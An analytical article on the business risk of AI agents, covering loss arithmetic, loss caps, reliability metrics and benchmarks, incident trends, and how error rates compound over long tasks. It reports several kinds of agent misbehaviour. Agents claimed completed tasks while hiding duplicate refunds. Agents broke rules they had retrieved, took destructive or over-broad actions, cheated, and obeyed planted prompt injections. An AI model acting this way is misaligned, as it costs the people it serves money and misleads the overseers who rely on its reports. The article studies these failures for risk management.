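# Reducing the risk of AI agents by engineering: fewer errors, capped losses, and proof against a human standard

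## What makes an AI agent a financial risk to the firm that uses it?

An AI agent is a generative AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that change things outside the conversation. The model is usually a large language model, the kind used in chatbots. The tools are ordinary software that can issue refunds, edit customer records, send email or run code. Firms first used agents at scale to write software, and are now trying them in customer service, sales and finance, mainly to save labour.

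Many firms hold back from using agents because mistakes can be expensive. An agent that handles a thousand refunds correctly may save a few thousand dollars in wages, but a single wrong action can cost far more. So firms have a person approve what the agent does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring agents, calls human approval reasonable for high-risk actions but points out that it cancels much of the saving once it becomes the default. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

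Engineers can lower the risk both by making errors rarer and by limiting what any one error costs. How much each is worth to a firm depends on what the agent's errors are like, and the firm can estimate it with simple arithmetic borrowed from insurance.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Agents have no single agreed definition, but the common ones overlap. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools for taking discretionary actions. The request covers only systems that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excludes ordinary chatbots.

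*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls a chatbot's failures informational and an agent's failures operational. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel. An agent that misreads the refund policy sends a payment by mistake, whereas a chatbot that misreads it writes a wrong sentence, which can cost the firm money only after a person believes it and acts on it.

The firm's risk also depends on whether it can undo what the agent did. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them. Looking up an order changes nothing. If the agent edits an address field, it can reverse the edit exactly by restoring the old address. A payment to the wrong customer can't be reversed exactly, but the firm can compensate for it at some cost, for instance by trying to recover the money. Other actions have no remedy, such as sending a confidential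 file to a stranger. Once an agent has taken an action of either of the last two kinds, a better model or prompt does not lower the cost of repair. Only different tools would have lowered it, such as a payment system with a cancel function or a delay before irreversible steps.

Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. I would not apply that figure to other work, though.

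Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. Claude itself classified the calls. The share is bound to be higher on a refund desk, where the job is to pay out money.

Agents' errors can also stay hidden. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes tests in which a tool call failed without making clear whether the action had gone through, and some agents repeated the action. Among the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. If the duplicated action were a refund, the firm would pay the customer twice, and a manager reading such a report would have no reason to look for the second payment.

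An agent also does not reliably stop when an instruction should raise a question. One test case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, involved an implausible transfer of $5 million. The agent attempted the transfer, which failed only because the account held too little money.

Sometimes an agent harms third parties. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system and then could not restore that person's place.

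Losses tend to stay with the firm that uses the agent because, as Xu and colleagues note, providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damages. They also point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. A firm comparing products therefore can't judge its risk from the model alone and has to look at what it has connected the model to.

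### Putting a number on the risk

Insurers split losses into how often they happen and how large they are. The Casualty Actuarial Society, in its textbook on setting insurance prices, defines frequency as the number of claims per unit of exposure, the basic unit of risk, and severity as the average loss per claim. For an agent, a convenient unit of exposure is one task, and an error that costs money takes the place of a claim. The definitions then become:

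- Frequency = number of errors that cost money ÷ number of tasks
- Severity = total loss from those errors ÷ number of those errors
- Expected loss = number of tasks × frequency × average severity

In the textbook's example, 2,000,000 insured units produce 100,000 claims and $300 million in losses. Frequency is 5%, severity is $3,000, and the average loss per unit is 5% of $3,000, or $150.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also split risk into probability and severity. They score agents by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. Their severity scale runs only from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a major one, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest. That may be adequate for comparing models, but in a business one error can easily cost thousands of times as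 much as another, so a firm has to calculate the risk in dollars.

Expected loss is a long-run average, and few firms live in the long run. Tail loss refers to the rare, very large losses that such an average hides. To measure it, take the loss L in each of many possible years and find the 95th percentile, q95:

- q95 = the smallest amount x for which the probability that L ≤ x is at least 95%
- Tail loss = a yearly loss L greater than q95
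- CVaR95 = total loss in the worst 5% of years ÷ number of those years

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. With 1,000 simulated years, CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 50.

If fewer than 5% of refunds go wrong, CVaR95 measured over single refunds instead of years would give no more information than the average loss. The worst 5% of refunds would include every error, so CVaR95 would equal the average loss per refund times 20.

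### A refund desk, worked through

A hypothetical firm processes 120,000 refunds a year. An ordinary error costs it $50 and a severe error costs it $500,000, whether an AI agent or a staff member makes it. The agent makes ordinary errors on 0.5% of tasks and severe errors on 1 in 100,000. Staff make ordinary errors on 1% of tasks and severe errors on 1 in 1,000,000.

On average, the agent makes 600 ordinary errors a year (0.5% of 120,000), which cost $30,000, and 1.2 severe errors, which cost $600,000. Its expected loss is $630,000 a year. Staff make 1,200 ordinary errors, which cost $60,000, and 0.12 severe errors, which also cost $60,000, for an expected loss of $120,000.

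| Per year | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 600 | 1,200 |
| Severe errors, on average | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Expected loss, no cap | $630,000 | $120,000 |
| CVaR95, no cap | about $1.96 million | about $0.63 million |
| Expected loss, $20,000 cap | $54,000 | $62,400 |
| CVaR95, $20,000 cap | about $108,000 | about $84,000 |

The agent makes errors half as often but loses about five times as much money. The average error rate doesn't show which of the two is safer, because it counts a $50 slip and a $500,000 loss as one error each. Severe errors are only 0.2% of the agent's errors, too few to affect the error rate much, but they cause 95% of its losses.

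The CVaR95 figures assume that errors occur independently of one another. On that assumption, the agent makes no severe errors in about three years out of ten, and in such a year it costs the firm $30,000, much less than the staff cost. In the worst 5% of years, it makes three or more severe errors, and the loss averages nearly $2 million.

Making ordinary errors rarer would barely reduce the firm's losses, because the agent would still lose $600,000 a year even if it made none. To match the staff's annual loss of $120,000 through fewer severe errors alone, the firm would have to cut their rate from 1 in 100,000 tasks to about 1 in 667,000.

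A firm can also use a loss cap, which is a limit, enforced outside the model, on what an agent can spend, change or destroy. Suppose a cap limits the loss from each severe error to $20,000. The agent's severe errors then cost 1.2 × $20,000, or $24,000, and its total falls to $54,000. The staff's severe errors cost $2,400 under the same cap, and their total is $62,400. The agent is now cheaper than the staff, though the model is no better. Any cap below about $27,800 would also make the agent cheaper.

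With the cap, the agent still makes ten times as many severe errors as the staff, so its bad years remain worse than theirs. But the gap shrinks from $1.3 million to about $24,000, which most firms could tolerate.

An insurance policy also has a limit, but it caps what the insurer pays and leaves any excess loss with the firm, whereas an engineered cap prevents the excess loss. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, more accurate insurance pricing did not change CVaR95, which fell only when controls intervened before the agent acted.

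### The basic test of acceptability

A firm does not need an agent that never errs. It needs one that is worth having after the firm has paid for its mistakes and for the means of containing them:

Benefit > cost of controls + remaining expected loss

A firm that buys insurance adds the premium to the costs that the agent's benefit must cover. That benefit includes the labour saved and, where the agent replaces staff, the losses from errors those staff would have made. Without a cap, the refund-desk agent's benefit must cover $630,000. Avoided staff errors account for $120,000 of this, so the other $510,000, or $4.25 per refund, must come from saved labour or other gains. With the cap applied to both agent and staff, the agent's errors cost $8,400 less than the staff's, so the labour saved only has to cover the cost of any extra controls the agent needs.

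Reviewers cost money, approvals take time, and a strict limit will block some legitimate refunds along with the bad ones, so a firm benefits from choosing carefully where to apply these controls. Xu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which runs to review, using 1,000 real runs of coding agents to which they had assigned dollar losses. Choosing by the actions in the run and the value at stake required reviewing 18.8% of runs to reach a CVaR95 of about $3,100. Letting a panel of AI reviewers choose required reviewing 51.3% to reach the same level. The dollar amounts are based on scenarios built from public incidents, not on insurance claims, so the comparison is more reliable than the amounts. It suggests that a firm can get much the same protection with far less human checking.

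## How often do AI agents make costly mistakes today?

The error rates at the refund desk were hypothetical. Real firms rarely publish theirs, so nobody knows how often agents make costly mistakes in ordinary business use. The available substitutes are researchers' counts of errors on test tasks and counts of incidents that became public.

In recent tests, agents cheated or did something unsafe in anywhere from under 1% to more than 80% of runs. Some models are much safer than others, but the rate also depends heavily on the tasks, and the highest figures come from tasks designed to provoke errors. Public incidents have grown more slowly than the use of AI, which suggests that each use has become less likely to cause one. However, the data behind that trend are weak, and the largest losses appear to be growing.

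### Measuring reliability

Most agent benchmarks report accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. At Princeton University, Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure what accuracy leaves out. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and drew four dimensions of reliability from that practice:

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task.
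- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is.

They split these into twelve metrics. The one for consistent results, outcome consistency, uses the share p of attempts at a task that succeed:

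Outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed (p = 1) or all five fail (p = 0), because the result is the same every time. If three succeed and two fail, p is 0.6 and the task scores 0.04.

Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. Suppose two agents each attempt every task five times. Agent A succeeds on every attempt at 60% of tasks and never succeeds on the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. Agent B succeeds on exactly three of the five attempts at every task, so its pass@5 is 100% and its pass^5 is 0%.

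| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 60% | 100% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 0% |

A firm can give agent A the tasks it handles and send the rest to staff, but it can't divide the work this way with agent B, which might fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. Two customers in the same position could get different answers, and the airline could face complaints or legal claims.

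One measure of robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally, but only 60% when users reword their requests, scores 0.75.

Predictability has two parts. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. Discrimination therefore matters more to a firm that wants its agent to ask for help at the right moments.

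The safety score subtracts the product of probability and severity, described earlier, from 1:

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.98, the same as an agent that breaks a rule on 2% of tasks but always with the maximum severity of 1. A firm should therefore look separately at how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are.

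### What two years of progress changed

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds at a simulated customer service desk. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

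Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the team turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output, so firms may see more inconsistency in practice than the team found. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced faults into a fifth of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a separate AI model checked for rule violations.

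Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA.

| Measure | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clear improvement, though agents stayed overconfident on τ-bench |
| Safety | Markedly fewer violations by recent models |
| Outcome consistency | Little improvement |
| Discrimination | Some improvement on τ-bench, none or a decline on GAIA |
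| Robustness to faults and format changes | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest gains, with large differences between models |

The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, though most violations were of low or moderate severity. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more from run to run.

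Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B, so reliability needs to be measured separately. One objection is that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

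The objection does get stronger as models improve, because high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. By the formula, an agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. However, an agent with 99% accuracy could still cause substantial losses, since it would get 1,200 of the refund desk's 120,000 refunds wrong each year.

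### Tasks designed to go wrong

An agent can also cause harm while doing exactly what the user asked. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 110 legitimate office requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one request, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting with an employee about a formal improvement plan. If the agent states the meeting's purpose on a calendar that the whole company can see, it exposes a confidential personnel matter.

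The researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, gave each model five attempts at every task. They counted an attempt as safe if the agent finished the task without an unsafe action, or if it stopped and asked the user before doing any harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks. The figure was 37.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 23.6% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

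Under a more lenient measure that requires only one safe attempt in five, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 51.8% and overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scores 46.4%. A firm that tried each task only once might therefore pick the wrong model.

Giving an agent access to the company's rules is evidently not enough to make it follow them. GPT-6 Astra had at least one unsafe attempt on 30 tasks, and missing information was rarely the problem. Li and colleagues examined one such attempt for each task and found that in 15 of them the agent had retrieved the relevant restriction and then acted against it.

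These percentages come from tasks that Li and colleagues selected because they regularly led an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to act unsafely. They wrote 63 of the tasks by hand, and the model acted unsafely on these in about two of three runs. They used AI to generate the other 47 from these examples. A firm's normal workload would contain far fewer such tasks, so it could not expect the same error rates.

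The figures are also per task, whereas a firm needs a rate per attempt. GPT-6 Astra's 30 failed tasks could include anywhere from 30 to 150 unsafe attempts, or 5% to 27% of its 550 attempts.

Coding agents did even worse in a similar test. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in software projects. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments where commands really run but can't damage anything outside, and the researchers recorded what they did to files, permissions and data. Excluding runs in which the agent proved unable to do the job, the share of runs with a harmful violation ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

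Much of the harm occurred without an attacker. In 289 of the tasks, the researchers used prompt injection, planting text in a file, web page or email that an agent may wrongly obey as an instruction. Agents caused harm in 70.1% of these runs. Another 186 tasks contained no planted text and made a reasonable request, but the agent could do the work in safe or risky ways. For example, it could clear a permission error by giving every user full access to the files. The harm rate on these tasks was 68.3%. Defending coding agents only against malicious text would not prevent this second kind of harm.

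In the remaining 241 tasks, the project's files contained signs that the requested action would be unsafe, such as a note that a database was in live use. Agents still caused harm in 82.5% of those runs.

*SABER* also found that a more capable model can cause harm more often. DeepSeek-V3.2 was unable to do the task in 13.8% of runs, compared with 26.1% for the older DeepSeek-V3, but its harm rate was higher, at 79.6% against 72.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model which gets further with a task has more opportunities to damage something.

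I would treat the absolute rates with caution, because the models are older than those in *BARC-Bench* and the researchers designed every task around a hazard. The comparison between planted instructions and the agents' own bad choices is more useful to a firm than the headline figure of more than 50%.

### Tasks drawn from everyday requests

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) based the 100 tasks in *ShellBench* on common patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal AI assistants. The tasks include checking freight charges and replying to a clinic, and each comes with a realistic clutter of files, some of them outdated or contradictory.

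The researchers ran 19 models in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes action. They tested 94 of the 95 possible combinations at three effort settings, with three attempts per task at each setting, for a total of 84,600 attempts. To pass, an agent had to meet every criterion for correctness and every criterion for safety, such as not revealing private information.

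| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed everything | 36,301 | 42.9% |
| Failed on correctness only | 33,858 | 40.0% |
| Failed on safety only | 4,560 | 5.4% |
| Failed on both | 9,870 | 11.7% |
| Unresolved | 11 | 0.01% |

More than half of the attempts failed, but most of those failures would cost a firm little. In one task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220. In 518 attempts, its only mistake was not naming all the required files.

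The safety failures are closer to what a firm fears. Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 14,430 attempts (17.1%). Of these, 4,560 met every correctness criterion, so a manager who checked only whether the job was done properly would probably have approved the work.

Even so, 17.1% is not a rate of costly mistakes. In 340 of 846 attempts at the freight task, the agent failed a criterion that forbids recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the early release of certain charges. No money moved, and in a real firm someone might have caught the error before paying. Some criteria also penalise omissions. In another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the plan did not properly cover a child's school pickup. Koc and colleagues point out that they could not measure how severe a failure was or how likely it was to cause real harm.

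The grading makes the exact percentage less certain. An AI model judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. That sample is too small to correct the total.

Comparing *ShellBench* with *BARC-Bench* shows how much the choice of tasks matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed a safety criterion in 24.4% of its attempts on *ShellBench*. On *BARC-Bench*, it was unsafe in all five attempts at 53 tasks and in at least one attempt at another 47, for a total of at least 312 unsafe attempts out of 550, or 57%. The two tests also differ in their rules and software, but hand-picking tasks that make a model fail is bound to account for much of the gap.

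The results on consistency are somewhat encouraging. Across all models, agents passed all three attempts in 26.5% of cases and at least one attempt in 59.9%. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would pass all three only 24% of the time (0.625³), but it did so 48.8% of the time. Its failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks or settings, more like agent A's than agent B's. A firm can find many of these weak spots before deployment by repeatedly testing the agent on the firm's own tasks.

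The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent might, for instance, free up disk space by deleting a file that another team still needs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

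Choosing the right model can evidently make some errors much rarer, but a model with a low error rate on one test may do worse on another. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra failed a safety criterion in 9.5% of attempts, about twelve times its rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Road safety experts divide deaths by miles driven. Insurance specialists and AI researchers attempted something similar for AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) by comparing public incidents with use between 2023 and 2025.

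The incident index averages four sets of figures: incidents reported mainly in the media, lawsuits over generative AI, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the volume of messages and text that models process, and business spending on access to models.

Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. Growth of 350% means that usage became 4.5 times as large each year, so over two years the arithmetic is:

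- Incidents: 2 × 2 = 4 times the 2023 level
- Usage: 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 times the 2023 level
- Incidents per unit of use: 4 ÷ 20.25 = 0.198, or about 20% of the 2023 level

That is a fall of about 80%. The unrounded index values give nearly the same result, since 3.77 ÷ 19.26 is 0.196.

The total number of incidents still almost quadrupled. A firm that gives its agents the same amount of work every year would benefit fully from a lower error rate. If it gives them twenty times as much work, it should expect more errors than before.

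Trout and colleagues consider their data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions. They have only three yearly data points, and several of the series have no figures for 2023. But the ratio fell whichever source they left out, and by 2025 it was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level.

A more serious weakness is that the incident index barely measures agents' mistakes at work. It includes accounts that Anthropic banned and content that OpenAI took down, which mostly involve people misusing AI, and in some of those cases the company prevented the harm. It also includes lawsuits, which are only allegations and some of which are copyright disputes. Most of the usage figures come from consumers, whose chatbot conversations have little in common with agents' work, such as issuing refunds.

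Changes in reporting could also produce a fall without any improvement in the technology. As AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering its smaller failures, and businesses have good reason not to disclose theirs. Trout and colleagues suspect underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of the extra attention AI now gets. They also think the fall is partly due to users learning where the technology works.

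The only comparison possible within a single company shows a much smaller drop. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation figures per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison is also flawed, because a company that invests more in detection will find more violations.

Incidents per use may be falling, but Trout and colleagues believe the worst ones are becoming more expensive. In their 2022 example, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false claims by Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A few cases can't establish a trend, and neither of these involved an agent in the sense used here. But if the worst errors are becoming more expensive, a firm could lose more money even as its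 agent makes fewer mistakes.

### What the tests and the incident counts miss

Benchmarks rarely catch the errors that matter most to expected loss. Rabanser and colleagues gave each model five ordinary runs on each of 26 τ-bench tasks, or 130 runs per model. The refund-desk agent makes a severe error on 1 task in 100,000, so the chance of seeing even one in 130 runs is about 0.13%.

*ShellBench* is far larger, but its 900 attempts for each combination of model and harness raise the chance to only about 0.9%. Repeating the same 100 tasks would not help if the severe error arises only in a situation that none of them contains.

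Benchmarks also leave out a firm's own circumstances. Researchers count broken rules rather than dollars lost, and they test agents without the payment limits or approval steps a particular firm might have. Their results don't show whether the firm's staff would have done better on the same tasks.

Unlike benchmarks, incident counts can capture rare, expensive failures that no benchmark's designers thought of, but they usually come without a reliable count of the tasks agents carried out in the same period. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Nobody can calculate an error rate from those cases without knowing the total number of tasks.

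The catalogue also covers only deliberate actions, so it would omit an agent that misread a refund policy. No count can include mistakes that nobody notices, such as duplicate payments that an agent has reported as a completed task.

A firm can avoid some of these gaps by recording its own agent's tasks, errors and losses. But an error rate from short tasks may not hold for longer ones, because each extra step gives the agent another chance to fail.

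## Why do small error rates grow on long tasks?

Suppose that every step of a task has to go right, that each succeeds with the same probability, and that the steps are independent. Then:

Success on the task = (success per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90% of such tasks. To complete 99.9% of them, it can get no more than about 1 step in 100,000 wrong.

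Real tasks don't fit this arithmetic exactly, because some steps are harder than others and an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. But it gives a rough way to interpret a widely quoted measure of AI progress, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If that length is 20 hours, the agent can complete tasks of only about 17 minutes with 99% reliability, and of less than 2 minutes with 99.9%. Measurements suggest that the true figures may be even shorter.

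### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

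In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. In March, METR corrected an error in its calculations, and METR researcher Cotra (2026) gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The range is so wide because METR has few long tasks. In a January note, METR (2026) counted 31 out of 228 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

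The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if these times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of improvement was much more robust, with doubling times changing by less than 10%.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

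Doing many short tasks is different from doing one long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The refund desk's 120,000 refunds are also short tasks, and one wrong refund doesn't make the next one wrong. Compounding matters more in work such as closing a month's accounts, where an early mistake carries through to the final figures.

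### From a 50% horizon to a 99.9% horizon

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to calculate it instead.

Ord's model uses a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. It assumes that this rate, λ, is the same for every minute of human working time. If T50 is the 50% horizon and Tp is the horizon at success rate p, the derivation is:

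- Success on a task of length t = e^(−λt)
- At the 50% horizon, e^(−λ × T50) = 0.5, so λ = −ln(0.5) ÷ T50
- At success rate p, e^(−λ × Tp) = p, so Tp = −ln(p) ÷ λ
- Substituting for λ, Tp = T50 × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

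For a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours, the formula gives:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | 6 hours 26 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 3 hours 2 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 17 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 1 minute 44 seconds |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability divides an agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete at that success rate, by about ten. If better models double horizons every seven months, as Ord assumed, the 99.9% horizon would still take five and a half years to reach today's 50% horizon. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which would cut this to just over three years.

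Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two, but he considered the evidence only suggestive. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but it is shorter than that in METR's published estimates. Ord quotes the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes those for GPT-5.

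| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

Part of this gap may come from METR's method. In another January note, METR (2026) explains that it derives both horizons from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. Better results on very long tasks flatten the whole curve, which can lower an agent's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. Still, a firm that applied Ord's formula to Opus 4.6 would have expected an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times METR's estimate.

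### Falling hazard or a mix of tasks

A ratio below 0.32 is what one would expect if agents were most likely to fail early in a task. Researchers therefore tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ and a time scale s:

Success on a task of length t = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The hazard stays constant during a task if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Fergus Hamilton reported in January 2026 a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and Ord concluded in February that agents' hazard rates probably do fall during a task.

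The difference between people and models is large on long tasks. On tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a κ of 0.37 gives a success rate of 20%, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. This may be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but Ord pointed out in 2025 that pooling people of different ability would also produce a slower decline in success rate.

A falling hazard might sound like good news, but it makes high reliability harder to reach. If two agents have the same 50% horizon and one of them fails mostly at the start, that agent is less reliable on short tasks. For a 50% horizon of 20 hours, Hamilton's range for models gives:

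| Shape of curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 6.4 hours | 17 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| κ = 0.9 | 5.7 hours | 11 minutes | 50 seconds |
| κ = 0.6 | 3.0 hours | 1 minute | 1.3 seconds |

The longest estimate of the 80% horizon is about twice the shortest, but for the 99.9% horizon it is nearly 80 times the shortest. The 99.9% horizon therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. The 1.3-second estimate shouldn't be taken literally, since METR has no data near that range.

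Zhao proves that these curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure in each minute, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. In the first minute, the average chance of failure is 2.55%. After an hour, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the runs still on track are easy ones, and the average chance of failure among the remaining runs has dropped to 0.33% a minute.

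By the same reasoning, the hazard could even rise within every task while appearing to fall in the overall curve. Zhao shows that METR's type of curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 both meet that condition.

METR's data do contain a mix of easy and hard tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. As with agent A in the earlier example, a firm can give its staff the tasks that the agent always fails. If the hazard instead rises within each task, the better remedy is to make tasks shorter.

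Repeated runs can help tell these explanations apart. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed is (e^(−λt))², or e^(−2λt), which equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it holds for a mix of them. If the hazard rises within tasks, two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long, and if it falls, that task is more than twice as long.

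Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten clearly showed one.

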